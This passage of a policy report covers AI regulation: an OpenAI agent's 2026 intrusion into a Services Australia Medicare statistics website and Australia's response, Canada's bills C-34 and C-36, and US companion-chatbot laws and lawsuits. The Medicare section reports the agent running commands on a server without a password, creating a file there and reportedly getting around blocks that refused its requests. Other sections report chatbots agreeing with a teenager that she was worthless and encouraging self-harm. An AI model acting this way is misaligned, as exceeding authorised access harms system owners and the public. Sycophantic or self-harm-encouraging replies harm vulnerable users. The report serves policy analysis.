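White reports that complaints to the privacy regulator rose by 60 per cent in the year to mid-2026, and the new disclosure duty will probably lead to more.

### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

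| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
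| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | By this date the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard about it |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses the incident in public |

OpenAI wrote in the email that the model had made the server run commands without a password. The model had also read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says the agent also reached three other systems that month.

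Some security researchers doubt that this was a hack. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the website's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have reached the data by going where the site sent it, but an open address does not explain why it ran instructions on the server and created a file there. Albanese said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. As of late September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, which could settle the matter.

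### What did the law require OpenAI to report?

Under the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme in the Privacy Act, an organisation with a duty to secure personal information must tell the people affected and the privacy regulator about an "eligible" breach (OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breaches (NDB) scheme* (2023)). Broadly, an eligible breach is unauthorised access to personal information, or its loss or disclosure, that is likely to cause someone serious harm.

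The scheme probably did not apply to OpenAI, because the agent does not seem to have taken any personal information. If it had copied patients' records, Services Australia, which held them, would most likely have had the duty to notify. Australia's rules for critical infrastructure also generally require the system's operator to report a cyberattack. Both sets of rules are designed for attacks that the victim will notice and the attacker will not report, but in this case only the developer knew about the attack.

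No general law required developers to tell the government when their models misbehaved. As late as April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026) described existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind argues that AI companies asking for regulation often "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". White reports that she thinks cybersecurity rules plainly apply to frontier developers' work. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI companies operate outside the law. Police can investigate unauthorised access to a computer whoever causes it, but a criminal case usually needs proof of intent. That is hard to find when a company asked for research on health spending and its agent chose the method. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will not face criminal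 penalties over the incident.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, and that OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately.

### The planned AI law

When the government disclosed the breach, it was already planning AI legislation for 2027 and said the legislation might include compulsory reporting (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). It also commissioned a review from its own agencies, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate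 in both timing and method. It also criticises the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were not designed for this kind of incident.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks and, if Parliament agrees, would have legal backing that the much larger British institute lacks. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

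Several recommendations are tentative. The government is to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how officials can use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. A similar limit would encourage AI developers to come forward, but could also make it harder to punish them for what they reveal.

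Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would avoid the main difficulty in the Medicare case. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supports criminal liability for company leaders because these companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" (Bot Mutiny).

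A reporting deadline alone would have made only a modest difference. The government heard from OpenAI 83 days after the breach, but the company had not recorded the incident for the first 54 of those days. A strict deadline that ran from discovery could have saved at most about four weeks, and it might give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The larger delay came from poor monitoring, so the more useful proposal is a duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. That wording would also cover internal agents such as this one, which the EU's AI Act may not.

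The government was at fault for the nine days the email took to reach the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. If a law requires companies to report quickly, the government will also need an office to read the reports.

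## Canada's digital safety and privacy bills of 2026

Canada has no federal online-harms law, and its privacy law for businesses took effect in 2001, before Facebook existed. In June 2026 the government introduced two bills to change this. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would place safety duties on social media and chatbot companies. Bill C-36 would replace the privacy law. A single new regulator would enforce both, whereas Britain and Australia have separate regulators for online safety and privacy. Neither bill had become law by early December.

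### The bills that came before

Both bills have predecessors that died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament and any government bills that have not passed.

Bill C-63, from February 2024, would have given social media companies duties over seven kinds of harmful content. It also proposed harsher criminal penalties for hate propaganda and a way to file human rights complaints about online hate speech, which drew much of the opposition. The government did not agree to split the bill until December 2024, a month before it died. C-34 revives the seven categories, according to the law firm Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*, but does not change the criminal law on hate.

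Bill C-27 was the second failed attempt to replace Canada's privacy law. The first, C-11, died when Parliament dissolved for an election in 2021, according to a timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG. C-27 combined a privacy law with a new tribunal and an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. MPs spent much of their time on the AI part, which was vague about which systems it covered. After two and a half years, they had not finished work on the bill.

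Bill C-36, the privacy bill, drops the AI provisions of the earlier privacy bill. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that the government's national AI strategy promised targeted laws instead of a single AI statute. Leaving out the AI provisions makes C-36 easier to pass, but neither it nor the digital safety bill provides for testing frontier models, so Canada's AI safety institute would still depend on developers giving it access voluntarily.

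### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems detected conversations about violence. The company had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat.

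Before Tumbler Ridge, most of the concern about chatbots was about what they might say to vulnerable people. The case raised the question of how companies should handle users' messages. This affects privacy as well as safety, because a company can find a dangerous user only by examining conversations that other users assume are private.

Bill C-34, introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, has a separate division on chatbots, which C-63 did not cover. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies this by saying that chatbots interact "directly and persistently" with users and sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour. Marc Miller, the culture minister, cited the shooting when he defended the bill before a committee of MPs in late November.

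### Which chatbots would C-34 cover?

The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) defines chatbots by what people could use them for, regardless of how companies market them. To meet the definition, a chatbot must be available to the public through a website or app, converse in ordinary language, and give answers that its developer has not fully scripted. It must also be able to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy.

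ChatGPT meets this test as easily as Replika does, so the definition covers the general-purpose products that teenagers mostly confide in. Britain's planned age limit for romantic chatbots would largely not cover those products. Cabinet could exempt single-purpose systems, which might include a bank's customer-service bot.

A bigger limitation is that the duties apply only to chatbots with more users than a threshold that cabinet has yet to set, or to smaller ones that cabinet names individually because they pose a significant risk. The app in the opening example, which encouraged a 14-year-old to hurt herself, might not be covered until someone in government noticed it. Apps with few users can still be unsafe, and some of the companion apps that Australia questioned had no dedicated safety staff.

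A model that runs entirely on the user's own computer would probably fall outside the bill too, because a chatbot service must communicate over the internet to be covered. The blogger arcanistzed, in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, argues that the bill should be able to cover such systems however people access them. That would be hard to enforce, since a downloaded model may have no operator for a regulator to fine.

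### The duty to act responsibly

C-34 would give companies a "duty to act responsibly", which it defines as a set of specific tasks. A chatbot company would have to take adequate measures against the seven kinds of harmful content:

- intimate images shared without consent, including realistic AI-made ones
- material that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor
- content that induces a child to self-harm, suicide or disordered eating
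- content used to bully a child
- content that foments hatred
- content that incites violence
- terrorist or violent extremist content

It would also have to guard against harmful behaviour by the chatbot itself. The bill lists posing as a human or as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, and encouraging self-harm, suicide or serious violence. It also lists "manipulative engagement techniques" that foster emotional attachment in a way that may lead a user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality.

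The company would have to give users a way to report problems and a contact person to hear their concerns. It would also have to give the regulator a digital safety plan and publish most of it. The plan would set out the risks the company had found, what it had done about them and how well those measures had worked. It would also cover the company's own research into harm, which could reveal findings the company would rather keep private.

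In the opening example, the rules on both content and behaviour would cover the chatbot's encouragement to self-harm. Its conduct in the preceding weeks is less clearly covered, because agreeing with the girl that she was worthless is not obviously a manipulative technique. The regulator could add more types of behaviour by regulation, and this kind of agreement would be a good one to add.

The bill does not explain what counts as "adequate" for a chatbot, as arcanistzed also points out. For social media, it requires the regulator to consider how effective the measures are, how large the service is and what the company can afford. It also exempts social media companies from having to limit users' expression unreasonably. The chatbot duties have neither provision, so a cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all. Copying both provisions into the chatbot division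 would be a simple amendment.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects more broadly in *Everything at Once* (2026) that the bill leaves nearly every key component, including which AI systems it covers, to regulations that do not yet exist. Some of this is sensible, because a user threshold fixed in 2026 could soon be out of date, but it means MPs are voting on the bill when they cannot know how widely it will apply.

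Two AI safety advocates, including Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Global News that the chatbot rules are a good start but need more work.

### Crisis protocols and calls to the police

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a person. Canada's 9-8-8 suicide helpline, which is open day and night, should meet this requirement.

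The rule covers users of every age, so it would protect even a child who entered a false year of birth. But the bill makes no exception for a novelist writing a suicidal character or for someone who mentions a dark thought from years ago, and it does not specify when the conversation may resume. People who learn that certain words end the conversation may stop using them. It is also unclear which service would suit someone planning an attack, since a suicide helpline is not set up for that.

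C-34 would require the regulator to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, what information it should send and how, but it would not require companies to contact the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is lower than the credible and imminent threat OpenAI looked for in 2025. A company following the guidelines would probably have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, though nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

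Companies could still ignore the guidelines, but they would have to reveal more about their decisions. Each safety plan would describe the company's criteria for contacting the police and state how often it had done so, although the public version would leave out the circumstances of each report. The minister would have to begin reviewing the law within three years of the review clause taking effect, and the resulting report would have to recommend whether to make reporting compulsory.

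Families in Tumbler Ridge could reasonably find this too slow. The argument for waiting is that a legal duty to report could lead companies to report far too many people. Suppose a company has 5 million Canadian users and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each year. If the company reported them all to avoid a penalty, the police would receive 5,000 false alarms, each with private conversations attached. A few years of published figures would show whether companies report too little or too much, but only if the companies used comparable criteria.

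### The bar on under-16s

C-34 would also require social media companies to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. As in Australia, the ban would not cover viewing content without an account. The requirement would apply only to services that cabinet specifies.

Unlike Australia's law, the bill lets a company earn an exemption by satisfying the regulator that its service has adequate safeguards for children. This gives companies a commercial reason to make their services safer. Under a flat ban, a platform gains little from redesigning its recommendations for 15-year-olds because it has to exclude them anyway.

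MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the Act's order of events as "ban first, exempt later". Companies would have to close children's accounts and check ages until the regulator had approved their safety plans, but the regulator might not be running when the ban began. Children could therefore lose their accounts for months and then get them back.

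Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the regulator can assess the plans. That would also reduce the number of age checks, because exempt services would not need them. The government could do this without an amendment, since cabinet decides when each part of the law starts and which services the ban covers. An amendment would prevent a future cabinet from starting the ban before the regulator can assess the plans.

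Laidlaw also wants the bill to state that safety plans must address addictive design, recommendation systems, moderation and safeguards on interaction. Companies would then know from the start what they had to fix to win an exemption.

MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to admit most adults based on their search and posting history, while people who seem close to 16 would need photo ID or a face scan. To protect privacy, the bill requires companies to use the data only to establish age and then destroy it. A court might still find that the age restriction excessively limits freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. MediaPolicy.ca points to France, where a court blocked a ban on under-15s in August 2026.

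Like the British and Australian age limits, the bar does not apply to chatbots. Chatbot companies would have to check ages only if their product gave access to pornographic images. The bill's definition of pornography covers only visual material, so a sexually explicit text conversation would not trigger an age check.

### The new commission

The regulator would be the Digital Safety Commission of Canada. Cabinet would appoint its three to five full-time members for terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. Companies might have to pay for the commission's work.

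The commission would make many of the detailed rules and enforce them. It could summon witnesses, demand documents, send inspectors and order a company to change its practices. It could also turn its orders into Federal Court orders, so a company that disobeyed one could be in contempt of court.

A company that breached its duties could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company that defied an order, obstructed the commission or lied to it could be prosecuted and fined up to C$20 million or 5 per cent of that revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with C$20 billion in revenue, these maximums would be C$600 million and C$1 billion. Each day of a continuing breach would count separately, but a company that took all reasonable care would have a defence.

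Individuals would get less help from the commission with chatbots than with social media. Someone whose intimate image appeared on a social network could complain to the commission, which could order the company to take it down. For a chatbot, the public could only make "submissions", which the commission would not have to investigate.

### What C-36 would change in privacy law

The present law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is weak mainly because the Privacy Commissioner cannot impose fines or order a company to change its practices. He can investigate and recommend changes, but must go to court if the company refuses. Bill C-36 would replace the law's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act.

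The new Act would recognise privacy as a fundamental right. This would not by itself forbid any particular use of data, but it should count in a person's favour when a regulator or court interprets an unclear rule. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the Canadian digital rights group OpenMedia welcomes the change but objects that regulators would have to weigh privacy against other factors.

The bill as introduced would let people have a company delete their personal data on request and would give children's data extra protection, The Logic (2026) reported. Both measures would matter for chatbots, because a teenager may tell one things at 14 that she does not want a company to hold at 20. A company can erase a stored conversation fairly easily, but it has no simple way to remove what a model has already learned from it.

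C-36 would also give people rights over automated decisions about them. These could include estimating a user's age or closing an account, so the rights could matter to people whom C-34's safety measures wrongly lock out.

Companies would need a privacy management programme proportionate to their activities, covering security, staff training and complaint handling. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* adds that they would have to show it to the commission on request. An inspector could then find out how a chatbot company handles children's conversations without waiting for a leak or a complaint.

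The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The most serious offences would carry fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent, whichever is higher, according to *Canada Tables Bill C-36* (2026), a summary by the employment law firm Hicks Morley.

Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that the law will take effect in about 2030.

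### Taking companies away from the Privacy Commissioner

C-36 would rename the regulator the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. One of its members, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would handle complaints and investigate companies. A company or complainant could ask the commission to review the outcome, according to the law firm Fasken (2026). The existing Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, would keep only the job of overseeing how federal bodies handle personal information.

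Critics object mainly to the loss of independence. The Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament, whose appointment both houses approve and who reports to them. Cabinet alone would choose the new commission's members. OpenMedia says the commission would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whose job includes attracting AI investment to Canada. It adds that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators in this way. The blog privacylawyer.ca (2026) says the bill "completely sidelines" the Privacy Commissioner, which neither C-11 nor C-27 did.

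The government argues that digital safety and privacy overlap too much to separate. *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026), a news report reposted by Unpublished, quotes officials who gave children's data as an example. A rule requiring age-appropriate design also limits what data a platform collects, so two regulators could give a company conflicting instructions about the same feature.

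The commission and the Privacy Commissioner need not merge, even though their work would overlap. In Britain, Ofcom and the ICO are separate organisations that deal with the same companies and age checks. C-34 offers an alternative to a merger by requiring the commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing guidelines on age checks or on notifying the police. If the commission rejected the advice, it would have to give the commissioner its reasons.

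A merger would also make disagreements harder to see. A safety regulator may want a company to scan more conversations and keep them longer, while a privacy regulator may want the opposite. Two separate regulators would probably argue about this at least partly in public. Inside one commission, members focused mainly on online safety could overrule the privacy member after a private discussion.

Critics sometimes understate the bill's benefits. A privacy regulator that can impose large penalties would protect people better than one that can only make recommendations, and because cabinet can remove members only for cause, the commission has some protection from ministers. But Parliament could have given the same powers to the Privacy Commissioner, who already has an office and experienced staff. If the government insists on a single regulator, it could answer much of the criticism by requiring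 both houses to approve the members and the commission to report to Parliament.

### A teenager's chat logs under both bills

Suppose the girl in the opening example lives in Canada, both bills are in force, and her chatbot has enough users for C-34 to apply.

If a company does not have to check ages, a child can open an account with a false year of birth. This is a problem for both bills, because C-34's design rules for children and C-36's extra protection for their data work best if the company knows which users are children. If the company chose to check ages anyway, C-36 would govern what it did with a child's face scan. C-34's requirement to destroy such data covers only the age checks for pornography and social media accounts.

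The bills complement each other when a user writes that she wants to hurt herself. C-34 requires the company to recognise the message, stop the conversation and direct her to a person who can help. That makes the message more sensitive, because the company now has a record that it treated her as a suicide risk. Privacy law should stop the company from using that record for unrelated purposes such as advertising.

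A week later she is embarrassed and asks the company to delete everything. The bills may conflict here. C-34 requires a company to keep the records needed to determine whether it is obeying the law, and the best proof that the crisis protocol worked is the conversation. Under C-27, a company could have refused a deletion request when another law required it to keep the data. If C-36 follows the same rule, the company could refuse her request by citing C-34. The commission could prevent this by regulation, for example by requiring companies to keep the time and type of each intervention but not the user's words. A single regulator would be well placed to write that rule, which is a point in the government's favour.

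Now suppose she had threatened to kill a classmate. If a social media company removes a post that incites violence, C-34 requires it to keep the post and related data for a year. Chatbot companies would have no such duty. A company could ban a user, as OpenAI did, and delete the logs before the police knew they existed. The user could also ask for the logs to be deleted. Extending the one-year rule to chatbots would fix this, but it should cover only serious threats to others. Otherwise, companies would also store every conversation about self-harm.

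The guidelines on notifying the RCMP could not override privacy law. Canada's current privacy law lets a company disclose information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A suspicion that meets the guidelines might not yet amount to an emergency, so a company could follow the safety rules and still worry about breaking the privacy rules. MPs could remove this doubt by using the same wording in both bills.

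The commission might also want to read the girl's conversation to find out what went wrong. C-34 treats chat logs held by the commission as confidential only if the company had agreed with the user to keep them confidential. The protection therefore depends on the company's terms of service, which the girl almost certainly did not read. It may not cover her if a child's agreement is invalid, as the Italian authority decided about children's contracts with Replika. The commission could also disclose confidential logs if it judged that to be in the public interest. Making every user's logs confidential by law would be safer.

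C-34 lets the commission give approved organisations access to companies' data, but the inventories they would choose from leave out the content of conversations. Outside researchers could study how often a chatbot interrupted its users, but not how it had talked to them beforehand. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to study harm that develops slowly over many messages.

The privacy bill might give her parents more recourse than the safety bill, C-34. They could complain to the commission's privacy member about how the company had handled her data, whereas C-34 would only let them make a submission about the chatbot's behaviour.

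This assumes that both laws are in force. Cabinet could bring C-34 into force years before C-36, and companies would meanwhile collect more sensitive records about children under the old privacy law. Dufresne would still oversee them but could not fine them.

### Where the bills stand

| | C-34 | C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Minister | Marc Miller, culture | Evan Solomon, AI |
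| Stage in the House of Commons | In committee in early December | At second reading in late August |
| Highest penalty from the commission | C$10 million or 3 per cent of revenue | C$10 million or 3 per cent of revenue |
| Highest fine for an offence | C$20 million or 5 per cent of revenue | C$25 million or 5 per cent of revenue |
| Start | Dates that cabinet will set | About 2030, by Geist's estimate |

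C-34 is the more advanced of the two bills. On 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The bill would then need a final vote in the Commons and Senate approval. Miller has said repeatedly that he is open to amendments and has shown interest in adding large gaming platforms such as Roblox. The Liberals have a majority, so the opposition parties can change the bill only if he agrees.

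The Conservatives have concentrated on hate speech. C-34 uses a civil standard, covering content that expresses "detestation or vilification" of a group and is likely to foment it, but the Conservatives want the stricter criminal standard. The government answers that the bill sends nobody to prison. The bill also doesn't require companies to remove hate speech, only to reduce the risk that users will encounter it. Critics reply that the penalties would encourage companies to remove too much content, as opponents of Britain's Act also argue.

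Other witnesses and campaigners want changes to the bill's structure. In testimony in November, OpenMedia called for a more independent commission, protection of users' rights in safety plans and a rethink of the age checks (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). The Canadian Bar Association seeks amendments to protect children's distinct rights (*The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety*). Young people were among those who called for a stronger bill before the second-reading debate (Griffin, 2026, *‘Waiting too long’*).

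Dufresne has not opposed C-34. A separate Senate bill would also restrict children's access to online pornography. Collins (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* that Dufresne told MPs the two bills could coexist if Parliament did not harmonise them.

C-36 has further to go. In late August, Parliament's website listed it at second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. The order in which the bills pass matters because C-36 gives its privacy powers to a commission that C-34 would create. If C-34 failed, MPs would have to find another enforcer for the privacy law, and the Privacy Commissioner would be the obvious candidate.

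## US child-protection rules for chatbots: states, courts and Congress

The United States has no national regulator for online safety and no general federal privacy law. The nearest equivalent to a regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. For example, the FTC can pursue a company for breaking its own privacy policy, but no federal law requires a chatbot company to give the agency a safety plan.

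Several states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and about 20 have general privacy laws. State attorneys general enforce consumer law, and families can sue over injuries and deaths. The First Amendment to the US Constitution constrains all of these measures because it sharply limits laws about what people may say or read.

### California's SB 243

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's companion-chatbot law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Like the definition in Canada's bill, this one is based on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. The law exempts customer-service bots, simple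 voice assistants, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

The first duty is disclosure. A company must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise believe the chatbot was human. It must also warn everyone that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.

A company may not let its chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a helpline. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. Unlike the Canadian bill, the law does not require the chatbot to end the conversation.

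Three further duties apply when the company knows that a user is a minor:

- It must tell the user that the chatbot is AI.
- At least every three hours during continuing use, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

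The last duty seems to leave a gap for sexual role-play in text, if the chatbot never directly tells the child to do anything.

From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many times they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. The office will publish the data, but the number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a company detects distress well or that its users are unusually distressed.

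The law relies on private lawsuits for enforcement rather than assigning the job to an agency. Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An early version restricted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines also use to keep people playing, according to a California Legislature analysis. Amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result, according to a later analysis by the legislature.

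If the girl in the opening example lived in California, the suicide protocol would cover her even though she had entered a false year of birth, but the duties to minors would not apply because the company would not know her age. The law would also do little about the weeks in which the chatbot agreed that she was worthless. She could sue only after she was injured, for example if the chatbot then encouraged her to hurt herself and she did.

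A companion measure, AB 489, bars AI companies from implying that a chatbot's answers come from a licensed health professional, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots.

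### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's law took effect two months before California's. The New York law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The table compares the two laws as the states passed them in 2025. Its information on New York's penalties comes from a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

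| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | If users could be misled, and always for known minors | For all users, at the start and every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol with crisis referrals | Protocol with crisis referrals |
| Extra duties to minors | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | None |
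| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

New York's notice at the start of a conversation need not appear more than once a day, but it would still reach more children than California's reminder, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night would never reach the three-hour mark. A lonely child may already know that her chatbot is a machine, and neither state has evidence that such notices make users less dependent.

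New York's attorney general can act before anyone has been hurt, which a private claimant in California cannot do. A violation lasting a whole year would bring penalties of about $5.5 million, a modest sum for a large company. The money goes to suicide prevention programmes, WSHU (2025) reported.

Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026 with companion-chatbot laws due to take effect in January 2027. Washington's requires hourly reminders for minors and bans manipulative techniques that keep them talking, which addresses dependence more directly than anything in the California or New York laws. Oregon's lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, as California's does.

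### The first wrongful-death case

Character.AI lets users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app "misrepresents itself as a real person" and as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

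More families sued, and in October 2025, a year after Garcia's claim, Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s. The company called the steps "more conservative than our peers", as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. No American law required the ban, but the company was under pressure from the lawsuits. The FTC had also demanded information from it weeks earlier, as had Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

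In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Like a regulator, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, make it pay for harm and frighten its competitors into changing their products. But a lawsuit starts only after someone is hurt, and a settlement usually keeps the evidence private and sets no rule for other companies.

State attorneys general can partly make up for this. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, seeking penalties, the company's profits and a permanent court order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". That description covers a chatbot agreeing with a child that she is worthless more clearly than the rules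 in SB 243 do.

Attorneys general also use informal pressure. California's Rob Bonta met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after a family alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response (Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). In January 2026, Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images made with Grok.

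### Is a chatbot's output speech or a product?

Garcia's case produced the best-known ruling on this question. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries that a defective product causes. American courts have generally refused to apply that law to the ideas in books, films and games, partly because of the First Amendment. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbots' words deserved the same protection.

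Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports. In a passage quoted by Futurism, she said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind behind chatbots) "are speech". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, so it could have raised the First Amendment again later in the case.

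Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the product liability claims go ahead, including those against Google.

The distinction works well for some features, such as an app's failure to check ages, which is a design choice whatever its characters say. The distinction is harder to apply when the chatbot's words cause the harm. In the opening example, a lawyer for the girl could call the chatbot's constant agreement a defect in how the company trained it. The company could reply that agreeing with someone plainly expresses an idea.

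Free-speech advocates think the ruling was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that the judge gave the First Amendment only "cursory" attention, although First Amendment defenses had defeated similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the decision a mistake. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project answer in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue is whether the model is a defective product that foreseeably harms young people.

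People use chatbots to discuss politics, religion and their own lives, and a government that could freely censor the answers would have great power over what people read. But that doesn't mean a company should escape liability for every design decision because its product communicates in words. Conway's approach at least lets a court examine those decisions.

The parties settled before any appeal court could review the ruling, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give families false hope, or that a flood of lawsuits might "extinguish the AI industry".

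Another possible defence is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. It probably does not cover text written by a company's own model. American law therefore has a gap similar to the one in Britain's Online Safety Act, but in the US the gap helps the injured person, because the company cannot easily blame another user.

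### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of its chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company had more than $50 million in debt and cited high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits contributed to its failure, but these accounts do not show that they caused it.

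The company planned to sell its app together with users' conversations. Within days, forty attorneys general told the court that any sale should protect children and consumers (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026)). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed terms.

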